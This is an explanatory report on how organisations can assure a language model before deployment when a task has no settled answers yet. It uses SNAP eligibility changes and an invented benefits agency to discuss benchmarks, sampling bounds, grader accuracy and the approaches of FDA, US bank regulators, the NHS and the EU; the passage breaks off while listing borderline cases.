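# Pre-deployment assurance for language models in domains with no ground truth yet

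## What it means to have no ground truth yet

An organisation that wants to use a language model for a serious task has to decide beforehand whether the model will be right often enough. It usually does this by comparing the model's output with ground truth, meaning answers or outcomes that people accept as correct. Some tasks have no ground truth yet. For these, pre-deployment assurance (showing before release that a system is acceptable for its intended use) has to rest on other evidence.

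Where ground truth exists, it usually takes the form of a labelled benchmark, a set of test questions with an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability of interest. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) built one for *LLMs in social services*, a study of chatbots for caseworkers who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme once known as food stamps. They prompted GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions based on federal data about common errors in SNAP cases. SNAP quality-control auditors then revised the questions and marked the right answers, and at least two auditors verified each answer. The finished benchmark has 770 questions.

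With such a key, the deployment decision is close to arithmetic. The organisation runs the model on the questions, counts the mistakes, and compares the rate with its tolerable error rate, the highest rate of serious errors it has agreed in advance to accept. Gosciak and colleagues counted the mistakes of a chatbot built for caseworkers in Los Angeles, which got 85% of their study's questions right. People can argue over whether 85% is enough, but they have little reason to dispute the figure itself.

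### Why the answers may be missing

Ground truth is commonly missing because outcomes arrive late, labels cost too much, experts disagree, or the task is too new for anyone to have settled the answers. Waiting helps in only some of these cases, so it matters which one applies.

The most familiar problem is that outcomes arrive late. In benefits work, the outcome that matters is whether eligible people got their money, and Gosciak and colleagues note that such outcomes lie "very far downstream" of a caseworker's conversation, with many other influences in between. Appeal decisions are more usable. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) takes its cases from California's public registry of benefit appeal decisions, where each record contains the agency's justification, the claimant's objection and the result. Each record is nearly a ready-made label, and more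 accumulate over time. But the registry holds only contested decisions, so it misses claimants who believe a wrong answer and don't appeal.

Sometimes the answers could be known, but nobody has paid to get them. *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (Du, Advani and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at the survey company Qualtrics, where extending a model to two new domains in ten languages requires twenty new sets of labels. Expert time costs even more. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models answer SNAP questions, has 2,931 grading criteria validated by policy experts. To check which model could apply those criteria reliably, Vals AI compared the candidates' grades with expert grades on only 124 of them. Spending more money can ease this kind of shortage, but waiting can't. Labels also go out of date. Gosciak and colleagues warn that their answer key may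 need updating because Congress has since changed who is eligible.

Disagreement among experts is harder to buy off. The usual practice is to collect several human ratings of an item and merge them into one "gold label". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that this assumes a single correct rating, and that many tasks have none. Whether a comment is toxic, for instance, can depend on the cultural setting in which one reads it. They compared five commercial models as graders of toxicity, and the usual way of choosing among them picked one that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for such ambiguity. More ratings would describe the disagreement more precisely without ending it. What ends it is a decision, by a court or by the organisation itself, about which answer will count. (How to measure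 disagreement is a matter for expert review.)

The last reason is newness, and SNAP is again the example. On 4 July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act narrowed the groups of non-citizens who can receive the benefit, with immediate effect. Two months later, the US Department of Agriculture's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) told states that detailed guidance was still to come. The department issued its guidance on non-citizens on 31 October. According to its *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Implementation of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, the period in which it would overlook states' mistakes ended the next day. Agri-Pulse quoted a Connecticut official as saying that caseworkers without adequate guidance make "their best estimate or best guess".

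Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued in November. Within weeks a federal judge found that the October guidance had added to the confusion, and gave the states until April 2026 before errors would count. Courthouse News' *Judge gives states more time to meet new SNAP rules for immigrants* (2025) reports the ruling. By the time of that ruling, the department had issued clarifications, and a lawyer for New York told the court that the eligibility questions were resolved. But on 17 September 2026 the same judge held the October guidance contrary to law, because it listed refugees and some others as ineligible even after they had become lawful permanent residents. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USDA issues OBBBA implementation memo limiting SNAP eligibility* sets out the sequence. The correct answer took more than fourteen months to settle, and an answer key that followed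 the official guidance in November 2025 would have marked wrong answers as right for those permanent residents.

### Why a good score elsewhere does not settle the matter

An organisation without ground truth for its own task will naturally look at scores on tasks that have it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together across models, and scores on tests of different abilities diverge, then the scores probably reflect a real ability and can be used to predict performance on new, related tasks. Few benchmarks come with this kind of support. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and that fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

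Small changes in a task can change the score. When Gosciak and colleagues put 89 of their questions to the Los Angeles chatbot in two forms, it got 85% right as multiple choice and 76% right when it had to write out an answer, as it would for a claimant. Scores can also be lower when the rules are recent. Vals AI found that models did worse on average on questions about the 2025 changes to SNAP, except on questions about who is exempt from the new work requirements, which scored in the upper half. Vals AI suspects this is because people had written a great deal about work requirements and the models had trained on it. If so, models will probably do poorly on a law so new that hardly anyone has written about it.

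The overall leader on a general leaderboard may also be the wrong choice for a given job. *CoEval* (2026) describes a method that generates a fresh test from a description of the user's task and ranks models on it. Across four new domains, three different models came first. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Practitioners seem to know this. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), 61% of participants said they often start with automatic metrics when they evaluate prompts, and some complained that the metrics did not apply to their problem.

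A score on a related benchmark also cannot be converted into the error rate one needs. As of 12 October 2026, the best model on the Public Benefits Bench, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93% of the grading criteria. The remaining 23% includes both trivial omissions and dangerous mistakes. Failing to give someone an office's opening hours is less serious than misleading them about eligibility, and Vals AI says it would like to classify questions by their stakes in future. The rate of serious errors could be far below 23% and still be far too high.

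### The model and the system around it

The scores so far are for models or chatbots under test conditions. A caseworker receives the output of a larger system, which consists of the model, the prompt (the organisation's standing instructions to the model), the documents that a search step retrieves, and the people who read and correct the result. The organisation has to justify this whole system.

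*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) describes a Los Angeles chatbot that draws only on documents its developers have vetted, cites them, and replies that it does not know when a question falls outside its scope. In a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers, about 65% of those with access used it, and usage declined over time.

The set-up around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Vals AI tested twelve models in four set-ups. On average, they met 28.2% of the criteria with neither web search nor the chance to ask the claimant follow-up questions, 32.7% with web search alone, 52.7% with follow-up questions alone, and 58.4% with both. The effects varied between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with web search than without it. An organisation that changes the search step therefore no longer has the same system it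 tested.

Human reviewers are part of the system and are easy to overrate, so a plan that relies on caseworkers to catch bad drafts needs evidence that they do. Gosciak and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers, most of whom saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers controlled. On questions where unaided caseworkers scored 38%, a correct suggestion raised accuracy to about 73%, while a wrong one cut it by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so a caseworker with the manual open may well do better.

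The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has floated the same principle for medical devices. Its discussion paper, as reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), suggests evaluating the final product as configured for use, "and not the foundation model standing alone". In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is for discussion and is not even draft guidance.

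### An invented agency, and the statistics it needs

The example used throughout, including its figures, is invented. A public agency runs a benefit that a law created one month ago. Its caseworkers receive 10,000 questions a month, and the agency wants a model to draft the answers. No appeal body has yet ruled on the law. The agency defines a serious error as a draft that would cause an eligible claimant to lose money or miss a deadline, and it will tolerate such errors in up to 0.5% of drafts, or 50 a month. It counts errors before caseworkers correct the drafts. The example resembles a real project. Code for America, a civic technology non-profit, has announced a tool with Anthropic that gives caseworkers answers about SNAP policy.

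This agency's main difficulty is that the law is new, but it also faces the other difficulties to some degree. Appeals will take months, few people know the law well enough to label anything, and those few may interpret its vaguer clauses differently from one another.

Nobody can carefully read 10,000 drafts a month, so the agency will have to judge them from a sample. If every draft has the same chance of being picked, the share with serious errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share overall. Picking the drafts that are quickest to check may make the estimate badly wrong, and nobody could tell whether it was too high or too low.

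Suppose experts check 100 random drafts and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If 3% of all drafts had serious errors, a random sample of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The 95% upper confidence bound is the highest error rate that remains plausible after such a result. Here it is about 3%, six times the agency's limit of 0.5%. For n drafts without a serious error, the bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3 divided by n. To bring it below 0.5%, the experts would have to check 598 drafts and find no serious errors.

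The "95%" describes the method. Over many repetitions, at least 95 samples in 100 would give a bound no lower than the true rate. It accounts only for chance in the sampling. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is more uncertain because it allows for chance in which questions were chosen. Neither estimate applies to questions of a different kind. The bound also doesn't account for mistakes the experts share. If they all misread the same clause of the new law, 598 clean drafts are little evidence that the model handles that clause correctly.

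Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a checker, human or machine, sorts good outputs from bad. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. Vals AI compared its grading model with SNAP experts and published a breakdown covering 122 of the 124 criteria. The experts failed 40 criteria, and the model also failed 33 of those, a sensitivity of 82.5%. The experts passed 82, and the model also passed 67 of those, a specificity of about 82%.

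When errors are rare, a checker with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise mostly false alarms. If the invented agency were exactly at its limit, with 50 bad drafts in 10,000, the checker would flag about 41 of the bad drafts and about 1,820 of the 9,950 good ones. Someone would have to read about 1,860 drafts to find the 41, and anyone who took the share of flagged drafts for the error rate would put it at nearly 19% when it was actually 0.5%.

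The agency's evidence will not arrive all at once. FDA outlines a sequence for medical devices that runs from benchmarking, through confirmation in clinical conditions, to monitoring after release. For the agency the order would be roughly this:

1. On the first day it has the law, any official guidance, and whatever its regulators require. From these it can begin an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for this use.
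2. It can also look up scores on general benchmarks and on older benefits, with the cautions above.
3. Within days or weeks it can test the system on synthetic cases, questions that people or models have made up, including some whose answers follow directly from the wording of the law.
4. As soon as the system produces drafts, qualified people can review a random sample of them. This is an expert spot check.
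5. Once the experts have graded enough drafts to form a calibration set, the agency can measure how often a model judge, a language model that grades the drafts, errs, and correct for it.
6. In shadow running, the system drafts answers to live questions while caseworkers go on writing their own and nobody uses the drafts.
7. A staged release, which widens use step by step, adds caseworkers' corrections and claimants' complaints.
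8. After months or years come appeal rulings and court judgments. They are the first real ground truth, they cover only the answers that somebody contested, and they may overturn some of the expert grades on which the agency relied to get that far.

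## What regulators ask for

The regulatory requirements for the invented agency will depend heavily on its sector and country. An English hospital that introduces new software for patient care must write a safety case for it. Supervisors of large American banks have left generative AI out of their guidance on models. A non-binding FDA discussion paper contains some of the most detailed thinking on how to test a system whose answers nobody can simply mark right or wrong.

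These texts differ in force. A law creates duties. Guidance describes what a regulator regards as good practice, and an organisation can usually depart from it if it has reasons. A discussion paper shows only which ideas the regulator is considering.

### Medical devices in the United States: a discussion paper

FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. FDA stresses that the paper does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future applications, and it leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that FDA's general policy on AI devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and that the main guidance followed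 years later. Formal guidance on generative AI may take just as long.

Until then, existing device law applies, and FDA is already clearing products under it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, gives the example of UpDoc, whose product FDA cleared in December 2025. By Innolitics' account, the product combines a language model, which handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol. The invented agency could use this design for the parts of its law that reduce to a calculation, such as an income limit, because it can test a fixed rule in the ordinary way.

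FDA wants a new approach because the old one relied on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In a passage that Eglovitch quotes, the possible range for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A large range is hard to cover, but testers can still estimate an error rate from a random sample, because the precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Before release, however, there may be no real questions to sample, and a tester who makes up the questions can't know how often each kind will come up.

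### The risk grid

FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts, and Innolitics lists four levels:

1. The function gives information without pointing to an action, as a cardiovascular risk score does.
2. It gives information that directs an action, for example by urging someone to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
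4. It acts alone.

The other axis is how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The amount of evidence required would grow along both axes.

Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain calls for emergency care or how to adjust a dose of basal insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting a stroke patient on clot-dissolving drugs.

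FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not change the judgment. Functions for patients may rank higher than functions for clinicians, because patients can't check the output. A conversation may begin with general information and drift into directing action, so FDA would assess it as it would realistically unfold. A device that sends everyone to the emergency department would also fail, because too much caution counts as harm.

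*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. In this comparison, independence stands in for probability, because a more independent system has fewer people watching who might catch a mistake. This works only if the people watching do catch mistakes. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, wrong suggestions made caseworkers considerably less accurate, so a supervised system may belong higher on the grid than its label implies.

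The invented agency makes no medical device, but it can use the grid by analogy. A draft that gives an office's opening hours would sit near the bottom. A draft that tells a claimant to return a form by the 30th would sit higher, because it directs an action and the claimant may lose the benefit if the date is wrong. Since the same system occupies several places on the grid, the agency could reasonably demand less evidence for some types of question than for others. But to show separately that two types each meet the 0.5% limit, it needs 598 clean drafts of each.

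FDA drew the grid for device makers, but it leaves gaps even for them. Covington notes that FDA doesn't spell out how much scrutiny each region would bring, how the regions relate to the three existing classes of medical device, or which generative functions count as devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two manufacturers might otherwise place similar products differently. The Chamber also fears that sharp jumps in requirements between neighbouring regions would tempt manufacturers to design around the boundaries. It objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default, arguing that risk depends on the path from output to action, including whether anyone reviews the output and how qualified that person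 is.

### Ten elements to benchmark

The evaluation would have two parts, which FDA says in its announcement are loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated. A medical school can't examine a student on every patient they will meet, so it tests a range of abilities and then watches the student work. For a device, the first part is benchmarking, or testing in bulk outside the clinic. FDA proposes ten elements, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. The table follows Innolitics' list and adds a last column of counterparts for the invented agency.

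| Element | What the tests would probe | Counterpart for the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: recognising danger and escalating | Escalating too little, too late or too often | Passing a claimant with an imminent deadline to a caseworker |
| Safety: staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, drift in long conversations, needless refusals | Declining questions about other benefits while answering those about this one |
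| Safety: calibration and deference | False confidence on contested or outdated points | Flagging a clause that nobody has yet interpreted |
| Proficiency: knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | Applying the new law correctly |
| Proficiency: gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | Asking about household size before discussing eligibility |
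| Proficiency: quantities and measurements | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Benefit amounts, income limits and dates |
| Proficiency: communication | Reading level, empathy, coercive wording, over-reliance by users | Wording that doesn't put eligible people off applying |
| Generalisability: robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, changed order of inputs | The same answer however the claimant phrases the question |
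| Generalisability: subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy | Equal accuracy for claimants who write little English |
| Agentic competencies | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | Not needed for drafts, but needed if the system could file forms |

The agency can test several of these elements without a full answer key. To test robustness, it can ask a question in five different ways and compare the answers. To test calibration, it can ask about a clause it knows to be unsettled and check whether the draft presents it as unsettled. It can also check arithmetic once the rule is clear. Knowledge of the new law is harder to test because the tester has to know what the law means, and the agency should expect many of the system's serious errors to be in this area. A system could do well on every other element and still misread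 the same clause in every draft.

FDA would want makers to fix their methods and acceptance criteria in advance and to base scoring guides on clinical guidelines or expert validation. It would expect graders, whether people or models, to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. Public benchmarks have well-known faults, since models may have seen the questions in training, the best models may all score near the top, and the questions may not represent real patients. More basically, Lenz finds that FDA doesn't discuss how a maker should specify what a device must do when its outputs vary, though acceptance criteria should follow from that specification.

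The Chamber dislikes the idea of "competency", which it thinks suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of the particular tasks a device is meant to do, with a plain account of where the device is unreliable. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because FDA already wants to evaluate the finished device for its intended use. But the disagreement does matter for shared benchmarks. Innolitics reads FDA as open to benchmarks that would let reviewers compare products, but a shared benchmark can't be built around any one organisation's questions.

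### Five forms of confirmation

FDA accepts that benchmarks may miss problems that appear only with real users, so the second part of the evaluation is clinical confirmation. It suggests five forms, which Innolitics lists in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on real inputs from past patients, adding synthetic cases where data are thin.
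2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic but its outputs play no part in care (the equivalent of shadow running).
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play the patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases, sometimes blinded.
5. In a prospective study, the maker follows the device's use on new patients, in some cases as a randomised trial.

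FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. A device's position on the risk grid would determine how far up the list its maker had to go.

All five have rough equivalents at the invented agency. It has a month of past questions, it can shadow its caseworkers, and it can hire people to pose as claimants. These methods mostly determine where the test cases come from and how realistic they are, not who decides whether an answer was right. Past medical cases often come with an outcome, such as a later diagnosis, but the agency's past questions don't have outcomes yet. After a retrospective evaluation or a shadow run, experts would still have to grade a large number of realistic drafts.

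### What to compare with when no single answer is correct

To address this problem, FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice", according to passages quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The test would be whether the device does at least as well as the reference clinician on the same task. FDA leaves open whether that clinician should be a generalist or a specialist.

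A panel's consensus can serve as an answer key, but using the median clinician as a pass mark still requires somebody to judge whether the clinician's answer or the device's was better. An organisation that chose the median worker as its comparator would therefore also need a panel or some other way of grading both sets of answers.

Either comparator can mislead when the subject is new. In the first months of the SNAP changes, a model could have matched the median caseworker when neither had a reliable basis for its answers, and a panel that followed the October 2025 guidance could have agreed on an answer that a court later rejected.

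A relative standard can also conflict with an absolute one. Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers make serious errors in 2% of the answers they write unaided, and the model makes them in 1.5% of its drafts. The model meets the standard of doing better than the caseworkers, but its error rate is three times the 0.5% limit. Claimants might still be better off with it. The agency has to decide before the test which standard applies, or it will be tempted to pick whichever one the model passes.

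Comparison takes a lot of grading, too. Suppose instead that the model and the caseworkers both have a true serious error rate of 0.5%, and the agency wants to show that the model's rate is less than half a percentage point higher. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model that is worse by that margin, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. A standard approximation gives the number of answers needed from each side:

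n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 2,460

Experts would have to grade nearly 5,000 answers. FDA concedes that confirmation studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", meaning they may be too small to establish effectiveness in the usual way, and asks for advice on sample sizes. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the hard part.

There is also a choice about what to measure. FDA would compare either the device alone or the clinician and device together, depending on the intended use. The invented agency's 0.5% limit applies to uncorrected drafts. Counting errors in the letters that claimants receive would be a closer measure of the harm. It would leave out errors that caseworkers catch and reveal any they introduce.

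### The response since October

FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, welcomed the paper. He told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors and an overreaction to them. Some lawyers doubt that FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The Chamber asked for examples of when a shadow deployment produces evidence reliable enough to support a review.

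There is a dispute over who should be accountable when an organisation buys a system from someone else. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a campaign by provider groups to make technology companies answer for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The makers do know more about the model, but a hospital knows its own patients and staff, and a maker can't easily test how a device will perform with them.

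Device makers have a similar problem with their own suppliers, because many will build on a model that another company owns and can change. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, including its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with permission. They would still have to prove the finished device, and FDA itself asks why a developer with little incentive to disclose would bother. (FDA also asks whether closer monitoring after release could make up for less certainty before it, a trade that belongs with the discussion of monitoring.)

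### American banks: guidance that leaves the question out

Banks have had formal guidance on checking their models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

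The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mild even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC promises that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

A bank could still apply the guidance's method to a language model. The guidance covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and products bought from vendors. Validation includes a check of conceptual soundness (whether the model's design makes sense for its purpose) and outcomes analysis, which compares what the model produced with what later happened. Both are difficult for a language model on a new task. No accepted theory explains why a given prompt should yield a correct answer, and outcomes analysis can't be done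 until outcomes are known. Lenders also wait years to learn whether a credit model was right about new loans, but they can test it on decades of earlier ones.

In April the agencies said that they would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request gathers views but sets no expectations, so it cannot fill the gap by itself. Banks must still follow the rest of banking law, including fair lending rules, whatever software they use.

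### The NHS: a safety case from both sides

English healthcare, unlike American banking, requires a written explanation of why a system is safe enough to use. This requirement comes from two standards that apply under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. A hospital therefore can't rely only on its supplier's paperwork and must assess the system as its own staff will use it. American provider groups would prefer to leave that work to developers.

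The two standards follow the same steps. The organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, and writes a plan that says in advance which risks it will accept. It identifies hazards, meaning ways in which the system could contribute to a patient's harm, and records them in a hazard log. For each one it estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely, adds controls such as warnings or extra checks, and estimates the remaining risk. A safety case report then presents the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for this use in this setting. When the system changes, the organisation has to revisit the analysis. (How to build such an argument is the subject of the next section.)

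Neither standard specifies a required accuracy or a test for language models. Both current versions date from 2018, and NHS England has since put them under review. Until revised standards take effect, these versions apply to language-model products, which their writers could hardly have foreseen. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn consultations into clinical notes, NHS England tells organisations to comply with both standards.

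This approach partly suits a task without ground truth because an organisation can combine test results with expert judgement and design controls, and doesn't need a single score. The weak point is the estimate of likelihood. A safety officer can draw on years of incident reports for a familiar system, but for a new one, "unlikely" may be little more than a guess, and it looks the same in the hazard log as an estimate based on thousands of cases.

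### The European Union: thresholds set in advance

The EU's AI Act is law, and it lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. That is close to the invented agency's use, but a tool that drafts answers for caseworkers might fall outside it. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task and don't materially influence a decision, but the provider must document its reasons for claiming the exemption. The provider will find it hard to justify the exemption if drafts regularly tell claimants whether they qualify.

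The main duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A public agency that commissions its own tool can be the provider. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep collecting data on its performance after release.

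Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must follow its instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks. Before first using the system, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, describing who might be harmed and what the body will do if that happens.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An agency in the EU that released its tool today would have more than a year before the testing duties began.

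The requirement to set thresholds beforehand is useful, and the invented agency did this when it fixed 0.5% before seeing any results. But the Act contains no figure, and a threshold is of little use until somebody can count the errors. "Free of errors" is an odd requirement for an answer key to a law that no court has interpreted. The qualification "as far as possible" probably makes the requirement reasonable, but it gives the agency very little guidance on what would satisfy it.

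### Britain's plan for outside assessors

An organisation that doubts its own objectivity can pay someone else to check its work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out the British government's plans to encourage this. The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, though independent assessors made up a relatively small part of it. The department projected that the market would grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were reduced. The roadmap is a policy paper from a government that has since left office, and it does not require anyone to hire an assessor.

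Outside review fits the FDA's preference for independent graders and guards against an organisation grading its own work generously. It helps less when a law is only a month old, because an outside assessor has no better access to the right answers than the agency does.

### Arguments, test results and gaps

| Text | Status | Written argument | Test results | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory standards under statute | Required, as a safety case | Serve as evidence in the case | How accurate the system must be |
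| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Partly, through risk management records and the rights assessment | Required, against thresholds set beforehand | The thresholds, and who scores the answers |
| FDA discussion paper | Discussion only | Not its focus | Benchmarks plus clinical confirmation | Acceptance criteria, sample sizes, evidence for each part of the grid |
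| SR 26-2 | Guidance that regulators do not enforce | None for generative AI | None for generative AI | The whole question, for generative AI |
| UK assurance roadmap | Policy paper of a former government | None | None | Whether anyone must use an assessor |

None of these texts gives an error rate, so the invented agency would have to justify its 0.5% itself under any of them. A safety case can read well even when its estimate of likelihood is a guess, and a system can pass a test with a threshold fixed in advance because the answer key contains the same misreading of the law as the system. An agency required to produce only a safety case or only a test result would do well to produce both. It can use the safety case to explain why the answer key should be trusted, and the test to measure how often an error occurs when the hazard log might otherwise say only "unlikely".

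## Writing the assurance case and fixing the thresholds

The invented agency can write most of its assurance case before it has any test results. It knows what it wants the model to do, and it can work out how a bad draft would harm a claimant and how many such drafts it will accept. Writing this part first shows the agency which tests it needs and makes it harder to build the argument later around whichever tests went well.

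### Stating the use

An assurance case holds only "for a defined application in a defined environment", according to the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The agency's statement of use might read: "The system drafts replies to written questions about the new benefit. A caseworker reads each draft before sending it. The system does not decide claims, write to claimants directly or answer questions about other benefits." The statement also names the versions of the model, the prompt and the document collection.

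This step is harder with a general-purpose model, because it will respond to almost any request. Under European device rules, a maker is supposed to state a clear intended use and then consider the risks. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that the maker first consider possible uses, with their risks and trade-offs, and then settle on the intended use. The agency will probably go back and forth between the intended use and the risks. If it finds that questions about backdated payments are especially dangerous, it can remove them from the stated use, as long as it does so before testing.

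Risk tiers can help with this choice. Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Self-regulating the Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, sort medical uses into four tiers. Appointment scheduling is low risk and needs local procedures and human sign-off. Summaries of medical records are moderate risk, and a clinician must confirm them. Personalised treatment recommendations are high risk and need formal clinical validation. Autonomous diagnosis is critical risk, and they strongly discourage it in routine care without extensive regulatory approval and safety trials. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* has three tiers, based on the consequences of an error, whether the decision is reversible, and how much human judgement the task needs. Reversibility is a useful criterion for the agency too, because a caseworker can correct a wrong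 office address the next day but may be unable to reopen a claim after the deadline.

Both schemes rest on expert opinion. Mohammad and colleagues proposed theirs in a comment piece, and the intensive-care framework relies on judgements of potential harm because there are no prospective trials. An organisation can use a tier to decide how much supervision to arrange, but the tiers don't include a limit on how often the model may be wrong.

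### Hazards and serious errors

Once the use is stated, the agency can start a hazard log like the ones that English hospitals keep. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress eliminating hazards where possible before reducing the risk from the others. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Safety engineers often search for hazards with guidewords, a fixed list of ways something can go wrong. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, applies the guideword method SHARD to Hinata, a conversational agent that NHS hospitals use with patients. The analyst draws the system's data flows and asks what would happen if the data in each flow were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong.

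The agency can do the same for the flow of drafts to caseworkers. A draft might omit a deadline or add a condition that isn't in the law. It might give a verdict on eligibility before the claimant has mentioned a second child. It might arrive after the cut-off date, or quote an income limit that is too low. The agency could eliminate the last hazard by having ordinary software insert the limit from a table. It could reduce the risk of omitting a deadline with a standard paragraph required in every draft. It can't eliminate the risk that the model misreads an unclear clause, so somebody senior has to accept that risk by name or refuse it.

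In Aftab's case study, severity is the worst plausible outcome, and the estimate of likelihood accounts for the system's controls. The agency can judge severity from the law and its experience with other benefits. It would do better to record likelihood as "not yet known" and name the test that will provide an estimate.

It must also make its definition of a serious error precise enough for two people to apply it in the same way. The basic definition, which covers only harm to eligible claimants, leaves several borderline cases that need a ruling in advance:

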